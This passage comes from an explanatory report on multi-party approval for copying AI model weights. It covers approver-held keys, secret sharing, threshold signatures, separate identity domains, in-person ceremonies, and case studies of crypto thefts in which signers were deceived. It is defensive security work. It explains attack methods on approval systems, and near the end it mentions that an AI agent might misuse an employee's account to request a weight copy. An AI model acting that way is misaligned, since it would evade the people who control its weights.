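- Administrators. The same few people may reset credentials, manage laptops and replace lost keys. Two systems with one administrator share that person's account, as well as his or her honesty.
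- The office. Approvers who work in one building use the same network and doors, and a fire alarm or a power cut can make them all unreachable at the same time.
- The employer. It screened all the approvers in the same way and can dismiss any of them, so a senior executive can put pressure on several in one afternoon.

The NRC's four kinds of link help check such a list. For example, security keys from one manufacturer are a shared design, and the help desk that replaces them is shared maintenance. For each item, a company can count how many approvals an attacker would gain by controlling it and compare that number with the quorum. At Ronin, the count for Sky Mavis's systems would have been four, or five if it included the DAO's permission.

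These components differ in how many approvals an attacker can get through them, and how quickly. An attacker who controls the identity provider can produce every approval in minutes, from another country. Pressure from an executive takes longer, leaves witnesses, and may fail with some approvers. The office matters mostly to an attacker willing to send people. A company that cannot separate everything at once should therefore probably begin with the provider, then the laptops and the administrators. It can separate all three without hiring anyone from outside, but the approvers will still share an employer unless at least one of them is an outsider.

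## Ways to verify approvers through separate systems

To withstand an attacker who controls the identity provider, the enforcement point needs evidence that the provider cannot produce. This could be the approver's own signature, part of a secret key, a login at an unrelated provider, a confirmation from a separately managed device, or the approver's physical presence. An approver who works for another organisation can provide several of these at once.

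### Approvers who sign with their own keys

The enforcement point can check the signatures of the approvers' security keys itself, without the identity provider, if it keeps its own roster of their public keys. A request then runs like this:

1. An engineer asks to copy the weights. The enforcement point records the file, the destination and a random number that it will never use again.
2. It computes a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
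3. It sends the hash to the approver's security key as the challenge.
4. The approver presses the button, and the key signs the hash.
5. The enforcement point checks the signature against the public key on its roster. Once it has enough valid signatures from different people, it makes the copy.

Stealing the identity provider's signing key does not help an attacker, because no step relies on the identity provider's assertions. Each signature is also valid for only one request. However, most security keys have no screen, so a signature proves that the approver approved something, but not that she saw the real request.

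*Threat Model* (2024), the security firm Distrust's design guide for companies that hold cryptocurrency, recommends this use of a hash for large withdrawals. The hardware can be an ordinary security key, or a recent phone or laptop with a built-in equivalent. Distrust assumes that at least one member of the team running the system is always compromised, so it also recommends that the company's stated policy set the number of signatures a withdrawal needs.

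Some hardware security modules can count signatures themselves, a feature that vendors call quorum authentication. In CloudHSM, a module that customers rent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), an administrator logs in with a user name and password specific to the module. According to AWS, an administrator who wants to run a protected operation with its older command-line tool first requests a token from the module, a small file that stands for the request. The approvers sign the token on their own computers, each with a private key. The administrator submits the signatures, and the module checks them against the public keys registered with it. The approval covers one operation and lapses if the administrator logs out or loses the connection.

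That tool applies the quorum to creating and deleting the module's users and to changing another user's password. According to AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI*, the quorum can also cover the use of a particular key, including using it to wrap (encrypt) or unwrap (decrypt) another key. A weight store would need this function because a company would normally encrypt terabytes of weights with a data key and have the module wrap the data key. If unwrapping takes three signatures, an engineer who copies the encrypted file and the wrapped key still can't read the weights without those signatures.

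In AWS's example, an operation needs two approvals, but the requester's own signature counts as one, so only one colleague has to approve. The approvers' private keys in the example are passphrase-protected files. An attacker who controls the tool that manages the company's laptops could copy all the files and record the passphrases as people type them. Smart cards or security keys would prevent the copying.

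AWS also uses the same key pair for an approver's signatures and for her multi-factor login to the module, so a thief who steals the private key file gets both her signing key and her second login factor. If somebody changes her password, the module removes her registration as an approver, so whoever reset the password can't use it to approve requests as her. She then has to register again, and the scheme is only as strong as the control over who may register keys.

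A company that uses its own signing keys has to maintain a second list of approvers. Disabling a departing employee's account at the identity provider doesn't disable her key at the enforcement point, so somebody has to remove the key separately. Otherwise the arrangement adds little work, and an approval takes minutes if the approvers are available.

### Splitting the key

A module that counts signatures holds the whole key and uses it only after receiving enough approvals. A company can instead divide the key among the approvers, so that no single device or person has all of it.

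Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose that the secret is 42 and any two of three approvers should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates points on the line y = 42 + 17x:

- Alice gets the value at x = 1, which is 59.
- Bob gets the value at x = 2, which is 76.
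- Carol gets the value at x = 3, which is 93.

The computer then deletes the secret and the slope. If Alice and Carol cooperate, they can calculate that the line rises by 34 over two steps, or 17 per step. The value one step back from Alice's point, at x = 0, is 59 − 17 = 42. Alice and Bob could do the same, as could Bob and Carol.

On his own, Bob knows only that 76 is the secret plus twice the slope. With ordinary whole numbers, he could deduce that the secret is even. Shamir's scheme avoids such leaks by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. With 101 as the prime, every secret from 0 to 100 fits Bob's value with exactly one slope. The secret 43, for instance, fits a slope of 67, because 43 + 134 = 177, which leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 101. Bob has therefore learned nothing about the secret, and more computing power wouldn't help him. A real encryption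 key needs a prime with about 77 digits or more, but the calculation is the same. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher quorums use more complicated curves.

Security products have split secrets among several people for years. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* describes storing the secrets that control a security module on small physical keys, which can be divided among several people. Oracle's *Quorum Operations* describes a key manager that splits a key into as many as ten parts, each with its own named user and passphrase. ICANN's recovery key is also split.

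Secret sharing can also control the release of data. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) describes a system by Zichichi and colleagues in which several parties must take part before anyone can read protected personal data. The system combines secret sharing with proxy re-encryption, which converts data encrypted for one recipient into data encrypted for another without decrypting it. In principle, a quorum could use this method to re-encrypt the weights' wrapped data key for a new data centre without any member seeing the key.

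In plain secret sharing, whoever controls the computer that reassembles the key can keep it and never need the quorum again. Distrust has the shareholders send their parts to an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that accepts no incoming internet connections and can prove which software it is running. The enclave encrypts the channel with a temporary key. Once it has enough parts, it rebuilds the original key in memory, but uses it only for requests that a quorum of authorised users has signed, within set limits on size and rate. So one quorum starts the machine and another authorises each use. A weight store that runs for months could be organised the same way.

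#### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures avoid putting the key back together. The best-known scheme is FROST, which the internet's technical community published as RFC 9591 in 2024. It produces Schnorr signatures, whose main part is a number

z = r + c × s

where s is the private key, r is a random number that the signer uses once, and c is a hash that depends on the message. Alice and Carol could recover the key 42 as 1.5 × 59 − 0.5 × 93. But they don't need to, because each can multiply her own part by c and add a random number before sharing the result. Suppose that c is 2, Alice's random number is 10 and Carol's is 5.

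- Alice calculates 10 + 2 × 1.5 × 59 = 187.
- Carol calculates 5 − 2 × 0.5 × 93 = −88.

The two results add up to 99, which is what a single signer with the key 42 and the random number 15 would get, since 15 + 2 × 42 = 99. The weight store checks the signature with one ordinary public key, and neither Alice, Carol nor any computer has assembled the key 42. FROST does the same calculation with much larger numbers, using remainders after division. It also gives each signer a second random number, which ties her contribution to one message and one group of signers. Signing takes two rounds of communication.

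If one computer generates the key and hands out the parts, that computer briefly holds the whole key. The approvers can avoid this by generating their parts jointly, though the procedure is more complicated.

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), which covers software that adds abilities to robots, uses a simpler quorum, a list of separate signatures from different publishers. The paper rejects FROST threshold signatures for now because generating keys and signing would both require an interactive protocol, and because the scheme would tie all the signers into "a single execution domain". For model weights, the compactness of a threshold signature hardly matters, since three separate signatures take up only a few hundred bytes. A list also records who approved, which a threshold signature doesn't show. FROST would be more useful where the accepting system can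 check only one signature.

The quorum's benefit depends on an assumption that *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* states explicitly: an attacker must compromise as many distinct publishers as the quorum requires. This assumption can fail even when the keys are separate, as when attackers obtained four of the Ronin bridge's keys in one break-in.

Split keys need maintenance that ordinary accounts don't. A departed employee's part stays valid until the company issues new parts, so enough former employees could together rebuild the key. If too many parts are lost, nobody can decrypt the weights. Distrust covers absences by giving each part a backup holder. The part is on a smart card kept in a neutral location that only the two holders can enter. Distrust also advises that the holders belong to different teams and live in different regions.

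A split key protects the weights only until somebody decrypts them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to list the ten most important areas of work. Hardware enclaves for weights and other sensitive components are fourth on the list. A tamper-resistant module for the weights themselves, much like the device RAND wanted in 2024, is eighth, described as something to "design and build". Until such a module exists, approvers can control the key with standard hardware, but the running model needs other protection.

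### Approvers in separate domains

A company can also keep ordinary logins and have different identity providers authenticate different people. Microsoft and AWS sell versions of this for backups, which attackers often try to delete before demanding a ransom.

#### Microsoft's guard in a second tenant

Microsoft's version uses a Resource Guard, an object in its Azure cloud that blocks chosen operations on a backup vault unless the administrator has a certain role on the guard. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* rates three placements. A guard in the same subscription as the vault (a subscription is a unit of billing and permissions) gives the least isolation. A separate subscription gives medium isolation, and a separate tenant gives the most but is harder to test. With two tenants, it works as follows:

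1. A security administrator creates the guard in the second tenant.
2. The backup administrator, whose account is in the main tenant, joins the second tenant as a guest who can read the guard, and attaches the guard to the vault.
3. When the backup administrator wants to do something protected, such as shortening the time for which the vault keeps backups, he requests a temporary role on the guard.
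4. The security administrator approves the request in the second tenant.
5. Azure checks the role and allows the operation. The role ends after the approved period.

If the security administrator has a native account in the second tenant, an attacker must compromise both tenants. Control of the main tenant lets the attacker pose as the backup administrator but not grant the role, while control of the second lets the attacker grant the role but gives no power over the vault. If the security administrator is a guest from the main tenant, he logs in through that tenant, so compromising it alone is enough.

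The settings can also undo the separation. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* warns that the recommended approval tool may have no approver by default, in which case it grants every request automatically. According to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*, a vault administrator with any of three roles on the guard can approve their own requests. An approval also covers every protected operation the administrator performs during the approved period, so it is a short standing approval.

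#### AWS and the loss of the main account

AWS (2025) launched multi-party approval for backups with a different purpose, which was to let a company recover its data after losing its main account. It works with "logically air-gapped" vaults, backup stores with extra protections. In the strongest version, set out by AWS, the company prepares in advance:

1. It creates a second organisation at AWS, the recovery organisation, with its own identity provider.
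2. It sets up a team of approvers there. AWS recommends requiring at least two approvals.
3. It shares the team with the account that owns the vault and attaches the team to the vault.

If an attacker then takes over or locks the main organisation, someone in the recovery organisation requests access to the vault. The approvers log in through their own provider and vote. When enough of them agree, the recovery account gets a read-only view of the backups and can restore from it. An attacker in the main organisation cannot quietly detach the team because, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, the current team must approve its own removal. If the company has not shared the team with its recovery accounts beforehand, it can do so during an incident only while it can still reach the account that owns the team.

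AWS advises companies to buy the second identity provider from a different vendor, to avoid shared dependencies. The second provider needs accounts only for the approvers, which keeps its cost low. Using a different vendor would have helped against the 2025 Entra ID flaw, whereas adding a second Entra tenant would not have.

However, the AWS arrangement separates the approvers only from the main organisation, not from one another. The team uses one identity service, so whoever controls the provider behind it can approve as the whole team. Whoever controls the rest of the recovery organisation can make the request. AWS describes the recovery account's access point as a "critical 'back door'" to the vault. This helps a company that has lost its main account, but it also means that a backup of model weights in such a vault has a second set of approvers, who need the same protection as the first.

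AWS also remains a shared dependency. Approval teams exist only in its Northern Virginia region, so users elsewhere depend on that region. If somebody deletes the identity service connected to a team, the approvers cannot vote, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting*. The company then has to name new approvers and open a support ticket, which AWS reviews. This is a sensible way to recover from a lockout, but an attacker might try to deceive AWS's support staff into helping to install a new team.

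In May 2026, AWS added a step requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code sent to the email address registered for them in the identity service (AWS, 2026). The code would stop a thief who has only an approver's open session, but probably not one who controls the identity provider and, through it, the approver's email or registered address.

#### Using separate domains for weights

A developer couldn't protect its weights just by switching on either product. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists a few supported operations, which involve backup vaults and importing certain keys for payment systems. Microsoft's guard does not cover operations performed directly on the original data. A developer could keep a spare copy of its weights in a protected vault, but that would not protect the live files engineers work with.

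For those, the company would have to build its own enforcement point that accepts logins from two identity providers and requires an approval from each. This takes little software because both providers send the same kind of signed assertion. The company also has to run a second provider for a handful of people, but approvals take no longer than before. The approvers still have the same laptops, managers and employer.

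### A second device

In large organisations, the approvers often all use the same centrally managed workstations. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* calls this a key weakness of multi-party authorization. The more alike the workstations are, the more likely an attacker who can compromise one can compromise several or all of them.

Google's answer is "three-factor authorization", which requires the person making a risky request to confirm it on a separate, hardened phone:

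1. An engineer sends a sensitive command from her managed desktop computer.
2. The production service that receives the command requires a signed approval from a separate confirmation service.
3. The confirmation service shows the command on the engineer's phone.
4. She approves it there, and the confirmation service signs a statement that it sent the command to her phone and that she acknowledged it.
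5. The production service checks that statement before it acts.

Approval on the requester's phone protects against an attacker who has taken over the desktops. As Google points out, it doesn't protect against a dishonest engineer, because she is approving her own request. Google therefore recommends combining it with a simple web-based approval from a colleague.

Whether phone confirmation stops an attacker who has compromised the identity provider depends on how the confirmation service recognises the phone. Google describes an engineer visiting the service's web page from her mobile device. If she logs in through the company's usual provider, an attacker who can forge her login might be able to confirm from his own device. If the phone holds a private key and the service keeps the matching public key, a forged login isn't enough. In the combination that Google recommends, the attacker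 could still forge the colleague's web approval, so the requester's phone would be the only safeguard. A company that worries mainly about its identity provider should require phone confirmation from the approvers too.

Google considered giving people a second workstation for sensitive work but decided against it. Users wanted much the same features on both machines, and maintaining two sets of infrastructure for a limited group was expensive and hard to sustain once managers' attention had moved on. People put up with more restrictions on a phone, such as a short list of permitted apps and network connections. Distrust, by contrast, assumes that any computer with a network connection is compromised and requires access to production systems to go through a dedicated, tamper-evident workstation.

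The two positions are easier to reconcile for weight copies than for general engineering. Google's engineers needed their second machine all day, but five approvers who sign a few requests a month only need a device to display and sign those requests, and have no reason to read email on it. The company will be most tempted to enrol these devices in its ordinary management tool, which would let an attacker who controls that tool reach both the laptops and the approval devices.

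Security modules offer a narrower form of separate verification. Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes a hand-held device for entering PINs and secrets. It sends them to the module over a separate path, so malware that records typing on the workstation can't capture them. The device belongs to the module's administrators, so it suits people who manage keys better than approvers working from home.

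### Approving in person

Approvers who meet in person don't need to prove their identity over a network. ICANN holds in-person ceremonies for the key that signs the root zone, the top level of the internet's naming system, and people from outside the organisation take part.

Distrust describes a ceremony for creating a key that guards against compromised equipment as well as dishonest people. The holders meet around a laptop that has no network connection, and two people have witnessed its custody since its purchase. Several parties have each compiled the operating system from source code, and their results should match, so that none of them could have hidden anything in it. The laptop draws random numbers from two hardware sources in case one is faulty or rigged. It generates the key, splits it with Shamir's secret sharing, and encrypts each part to a different smart card.

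For weights, a company could hold a ceremony once, to create the key parts that approvers later use remotely, or every time it makes a full copy. If the copy travels on physical media, as in the draft SL5 standard, the approvers could meet where staff prepare the shipment. They would see the destination on the label and the number of devices in the box.

If three approvers must meet in person, an attacker who controls the company's logins, laptops and phones can't use them to pose as all three. But the approvers then share a room, a machine and the staff who run the event, and an attacker could threaten all of them at once. The meeting may also depend on the identity provider more than the company expects. If a guard admits people by their badges, and the badge system takes its list from the company's directory, someone who can edit the directory can admit an impostor. A guard who knows the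 approvers by sight, or checks passports against a printed list, removes that dependence.

Distrust recommends stronger measures against organised groups and states. Transactions of significant value should need several keys, kept at sites hours of travel apart. Each site should have its own staff and check large transactions itself, without trusting the other sites. Against states, keys should also be kept in vaults that one person cannot open, and the company should have two separate implementations of the software that enforces its policy.

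If four people each spend a day on a ceremony, every copy takes four person-days, not counting travel. That might be tolerable for a copy needed to open a new data centre, which the company can schedule weeks ahead, but not for copies that engineers need every week. A ceremony also delays an urgent copy unless the approvers live nearby.

### An approver from outside

The developer's executives cannot fire an approver who works for an auditor, a government agency or another company. That approver presumably also has a different laptop, login and administrator from the developer's employees.

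*Multi-Party Authorization of Maintenance Prescriptions on a Permissioned Blockchain* (2026) describes a small test system for authorising repairs to industrial machinery. The four participating organisations are a plant operator, an equipment supplier, an auditor and a maintenance contractor. The supplier uses a private AI model to decide which repairs to order. The system accepts orders only after the auditor has approved the decision policy, its risk limit, and the key that the others use to check the supplier's work. The supplier sends a mathematical proof with each order, and the others' computers verify it without access to the model's weights or the sensor data.

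The auditor there approves the rules in advance and leaves individual orders to software. A developer could similarly have an outsider approve a list of permitted data centres once a year, which would take far less time than deciding on each copy. The list would not stop a thief who copies the weights to a permitted site and steals them there. The test system also shows that an outside party can check a request without access to the secret behind it, which a developer would insist on. An outside approver needs to know which data centre a copy is going to, but not what the model can do.

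The probabilities used for the shared provider give a rough idea of the benefit. If two of three employees must approve, all through one provider, an attacker has a 2.7 percent chance of success. If an outsider with a separate provider must also approve, and is as easy to capture as an employee, that chance falls to 0.19 percent. But if each person is reachable 80 percent of the time, the company can get approval for only 72 percent of requests, down from 90 percent. Adding a second outsider from another body, and letting either outsider approve, raises the share of requests that can be approved to 86 percent, but also raises the attacker's chance of success to 0.36 percent.

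The outsider's organisation is likely to be smaller than the developer and may be less well protected. This weakness is limited because the outsider's approval is required in addition to the employees' approvals, so an attacker who compromises the audit firm still needs the others. The greater danger is that the two organisations become connected, as the Axie DAO and Sky Mavis did. A developer could cause this by giving its auditor a company laptop or an account with the developer's identity provider, which would be convenient.

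An outside approver is only useful if the developer accepts its refusals. Google similarly says a company should make sure colleagues are able to say no before it builds an approval system. An auditor who depends on one developer for most of its income may find refusing nearly as hard as an employee does. A single outsider whose approval is required can also block every copy of the weights, so the contract has to specify how quickly the outsider must answer.

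### Combining them for model weights

These arrangements can be combined. A company that copies its weights a few times a year could require two of three employees to sign each request with their own keys on dedicated devices, and an outside body to sign it as well. The enforcement point would check all three signatures against its own roster. This rule would hold even if an attacker compromised the identity provider or the employees' laptops, or if an executive pressured the staff, and it needs neither a second identity provider nor a split key. For a rarer event, such as creating the key that protects all the copies, an in-person ceremony would be worth the travel.

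Most of the documented examples protect something other than model weights. AWS and Microsoft describe protecting backups and cryptographic keys, and Distrust describes protecting cryptocurrency. Google develops frontier models, but its book describes phone approvals for production systems in general and doesn't mention weights. Anthropic's announcement of its two-party rule did not explain how the company verifies the two parties, so it could use any of these arrangements or none. The lack of public descriptions is weak evidence about what AI companies do.

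| Arrangement | Compromise it survives | What the approvers still share | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers sign with their own keys | Identity provider | The enforcement point and its roster; laptops, if the keys are files | Minutes; a second roster to maintain |
| Split key | Identity provider; theft of fewer than m parts | The computer that rebuilds the key, unless they use threshold signatures; the way the parts were made | Minutes; new parts when people leave, and a risk of losing the key |
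| Separate identity domains | One identity provider or tenant, if the rule requires an approval from each | Laptops, employer, and the cloud vendor if both domains use it | Minutes; a small second provider |
| Second device | Laptops; also the identity provider, if the device holds its own key | Employer; the management tool, if it covers both devices | Minutes; one extra hardened device per person |
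| Approval in person | Remote attacks on logins, laptops and phones | The room, the machine and the staff who run the ceremony | Days; travel and working time |
| Outside approver | The developer's identity provider, laptops, administrators and executives | The enforcement point; any vendor that both organisations use | Hours, unless somebody is on call; a fee, and an outsider's veto |

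## Whether approvers know what they approve

Separate logins, approver-held keys and outside approvers make it harder to pose as an approver, but they do much less to stop a genuine approver from approving a theft by mistake. Independent verification establishes only who gave an approval. For the approval to be useful, the right person must also have seen the real request and judged whether to allow it.

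### Signers who saw a false request

The best-documented cases come from cryptocurrency companies. Many of them keep funds in a multi-signature wallet, a program on a blockchain that releases money only after a set number of key holders have signed. Each holder has a separate key, often on a hardware device. The attackers in the Ronin theft took control of the keys, but in several later thefts the rightful holders signed.

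Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project, required three signatures from a pool of eleven people, according to the security firm Halborn. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital* dates the start of the attack to 11 September 2024, when a developer received a message that seemed to come from a former contractor and linked to a PDF. The developer passed the file to colleagues for comment, and malware in it infected several of their computers. On 16 October, three developers with infected machines signed what looked like a routine adjustment. SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers* put the loss at roughly $50 million, and Halborn estimated $53 million.

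The screens displayed harmless transactions while the devices signed malicious ones. Radiant said its staff had simulated the transactions and verified the data beforehand, and that the checks "showed no obvious discrepancies". A careful deception is plausible, because Mandiant, a security firm that Radiant hired, attributed the attack with high confidence to a North Korean state group. However, Radiant had just lost $50 million, which gave it a reason to call the attack undetectable.

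#### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit's wallet needed three signatures. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint from the *New York Times*.

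All three used the same web page, run by Safe, a company that makes wallet software. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers compromised the laptop of a Safe developer and hijacked his cloud login sessions, which got them past multi-factor authentication. They then altered the code of the page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the altered code did:

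1. It checked whether the wallet and the signer belonged to Bybit. For everyone else, the page worked normally.
2. When a Bybit executive confirmed a transfer, it saved a copy of the real details and substituted different ones.
3. It sent the substitute to the executive's own wallet for signing.
4. It put the original details back, with the signature for the substitute attached, before passing the request on to the other signers.

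The substitute replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written, though it resembled a transfer of zero tokens. The attackers then used their program to empty the wallet. Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page showed every signer the intended transfer.

According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the forensic firm Sygnia traced the altered code in the Bybit theft to Safe's cloud storage and had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, had suggested that the attackers compromised several signers' devices. Sygnia's findings mean that a company could defend its identity provider, laptops and keys well, and attackers could still deceive every approver through a supplier's web page.

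#### WazirX and Drift

The exchange WazirX had lost about $230 million in July 2024 in a similar way. Blockworks' *We can’t afford to repeat the mistakes exposed by the WazirX hack* describes how the data on a web page differed from the data that the signers' hardware devices signed. The page belonged to Liminal, a custody firm that also held one of the keys. Liminal's system rejected the malformed transactions, but each attempt let the attackers collect another valid signature. Once they had three, they obtained the fourth and last from Liminal's signer. An approver at a separate organisation evidently adds little protection if that organisation also approves without seeing the real request.

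The most recent large case is Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, which lost $280 million on 1 April 2026, according to Garcia (2026). Two signatures from its five-member Security Council were enough to change who administered the platform. The security firm BlockSec (2026), which put the loss at about $285 million, reported that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign malicious transactions in advance. Drift's statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), was less definite and referred to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals".

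A signed Solana transaction normally expires quickly. The attacker used a durable nonce, which keeps a signature valid indefinitely, to wait until both signatures were ready and then take over within minutes. Drift traced the preparations back to at least 23 March. If approvals had expired after a day, the two signatures might have been useless by 1 April, depending on when the members signed.

| Theft | Signatures needed | Approximate loss | What misled the signers |
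|---|---|---|---|
| WazirX, July 2024 | 4, one of them from the custody firm | $230 million | A mismatch between the custody firm's web page and the signing devices |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | $50 million | Malware on three developers' computers, from one shared file |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 | $1.5 billion | Altered code on the wallet supplier's web page |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | $280 million | Phishing or misleading requests, with signatures that never expired |

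### Signing the exact action

Two changes would address these failures. The signature should cover a complete description of the action, and the approver should read that description on a device that the request system does not control. For a copy of model weights, the description can be short:

- the model and version, with a hash of the weight file
- the destination
- the number of copies
- the date and time when the approval expires
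- the requester, and a random number that no other request uses.

An attacker can change any detail that an approval omits. For example, an approval to send weights to a new data centre would also cover sending them to a thief's server if it didn't specify the destination.

The approver's device should display this text before signing its hash, and the enforcement point should check that the signature matches the requested action before carrying it out. Suppose an attacker controls the request system and wants a copy sent to Site B, while the approver's laptop shows a request for Site A. If the attacker sends the device a description naming Site B, the approver can see the difference. If the attacker sends it the description for Site A and then asks the enforcement point for Site B, the signature won't match the requested action.

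He could still try to make Site B look like Site A, for example by editing the directory that links site names to network addresses. To prevent this, the signed description can include the public key of a hardware security module at the destination. The company then encrypts the data key for that module alone, so a copy anywhere else is unreadable. People are bad at comparing long strings of characters, so the approver's device needs its own list of sites and their keys. A company opens few data centres, so it could update the list by hand.

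A screen helps approvers only if they can understand what it shows. Some hardware wallets can display transaction details, but Rivas and colleagues show that both the genuine and substituted Bybit transactions would have appeared mostly as unreadable data. The main clue was one field that had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had deliberately signed a transaction with that value in January. The researchers blame the signers for approving without careful checking, but also argue that a simpler wallet program, limited to transfers, could have shown readable requests and might have prevented the theft.

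If the enforcement point for weight access accepts only a few actions, each with a fixed, readable description, an approver can understand what she signs. If it runs any script that an engineer submits, the approver has to work out what the script does, and most approvers will trust the engineer's summary.

Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against set policies. An automatic check on the destinations of model weights could work in a similar way.

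Approvers may also share the display software. One altered page was enough to obtain all three of Bybit's signatures, and one altered update to a company's approval devices could do the same. Having one approver use different software from a different supplier would remove this problem, but the company would have to maintain both. Phoning the requester would catch a request she never made, but it would not have helped at Bybit, because the company had planned a transfer and only the request sent to the signers' wallets differed from it.

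### What hospital double-checks achieve

An approver who sees the true request may still approve it without thinking. The closest large body of evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, where rules often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked then compared them with the patients' records to find errors.

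Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses almost always complied, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. In 92.5 percent of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The remaining 6.5 percent had an incomplete check or none.

The required double-checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without one (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Few of these doses went without a full check, so the interval is wide enough to include both no effect and a reduction of about a third. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checking works.

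For another 1,577 doses, the nurses could decide whether to double-check. They double-checked 26 percent of them, and the odds of an error for those doses were 0.71 times the odds for the rest (interval 0.54 to 0.95). People may check better when they see a reason to. The nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful to begin with, and it is hard to separate the two explanations in an observational study.

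*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, concludes that the evidence is insufficient to show that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Of its three good-quality studies, one showed a significant reduction in errors, one showed none, and the third reported only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. No study measured harm to patients.

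Problems common in offices also weaken nurses' double-checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, low perceived risk and the lack of a second nurse led staff to skip checks. It also cites earlier work suggesting that checks become automatic, that each checker may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Reminders, training and barcode-based auditing improved adherence in some studies, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent.

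In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check. Only 60 percent noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the medical record. A wrong destination on a request to copy weights is a similar mismatch.

### Repeated prompts

Repeated requests can also wear people down. Many companies confirm logins by sending a prompt to the user's phone, which the user accepts with one tap. An attacker who has the password can trigger prompt after prompt until the user accepts one by mistake or to make them stop. Uber reported that in its September 2022 breach, a contractor turned down several such prompts before accepting one.

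The usual countermeasure is number matching, in which the user types a number from the login screen into the phone. Someone who isn't logging in has no number to type, so tapping out of habit no longer works. Hardware security keys avoid the problem more completely because there is no remote prompt to accept.

Security keys don't stop an attacker from repeating an approval request until enough people agree. An attacker who controls an engineer's account can submit the same request every hour, or take it to a different approver after each refusal. Under a 2-of-5 rule, three people can refuse and the request can still pass. At WazirX, even a rejected transaction brought the attackers closer to the quorum.

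A company can prevent this by having any refusal pause the request and alert the security team, who ask the approver why she refused. A dishonest approver could abuse the rule to delay legitimate copies, so the pause needs a time limit and someone with the authority to end it.

### From medicines to model weights

When applying the hospital findings to weights, it matters that weights are copied much less often than medicine is given, and that the person behind a bad request may be trying to deceive the approver.

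Weights are copied rarely enough that approvers have time to check each request carefully. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes per double-check, or 107 hours per thousand doses. If a company copies its weights 12 times a year and three people check each copy, checks of that length take less than four hours a year in total. Checks lasting an hour each would take 36 hours a year.

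Because requests are rare, an approver may go years without seeing one she ought to refuse. If every request so far has been legitimate, approving without reading has always given the right answer. A company could counter this by planting false requests, as hospital simulations plant hazards. With 12 real requests a year and four planted ones, at least a quarter of all requests would deserve refusal. The company would also learn how often its approvers catch a wrong destination, which it can't learn from a log of successful approvals. The enforcement point has to recognise the planted requests and never carry them out, and this exception needs careful design because a thief could exploit it.

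Catching a deliberate attack is harder than catching a wrong dose on a hospital ward, because the attacker tries to make the request look right. The attackers at Radiant and Bybit waited for a routine transaction and hid theirs behind it. A thief after weights would presumably choose a week when a real data centre was opening, copy the wording of earlier requests, and send the new one to the approver least likely to ask questions. Hospital error rates therefore probably understate how often approvers of access to weights would make mistakes, even though these approvers have more time.

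More approvers help only if they check separately. If three approvers each have a 60 percent chance of spotting a wrong destination, as staff did with mismatched wristbands, all three will miss it about 6 percent of the time when they check independently. They will miss it 40 percent of the time if the second and third follow the first.

Most office approval requests tell the approver what to expect before she checks anything. An engineer writes to a colleague, "Can you approve the copy to the new Texas site?", and the colleague opens the request expecting to see Texas. For a more independent check, the approver would check the company's construction schedule for the site due to receive a copy, type its name into her device, and only then see the destination in the request. As with number matching, an approver who hasn't looked anything up has nothing to type. The check fails if she asks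 the engineer for the name, so the schedule has to come from another team.

Each approver should also decide before seeing whether the others have approved. Otherwise the third approver sees two approvals and may reasonably assume that somebody has already checked.

### What an approver needs to know

Like the Air Force's two-person teams, people who approve copies of model weights need to understand the task. They should be able to answer several questions without relying on the requester:

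- Did the requester really ask for this? An AI agent or an intruder may have used her account. A call to a number the approver already has can settle it.
- Why does the company need another complete copy? If the purpose is an experiment, a protected interface may serve it without creating a new file.
- Does the destination have the same protections as the existing store, and who confirmed this?
- How many copies exist already, and does anyone plan to delete one? A request for a replacement is suspicious if the original stays in place.
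- Why now? Urgency is a standard tool of deception.

An approver also has to know that she may refuse, and whom to tell if something seems wrong.
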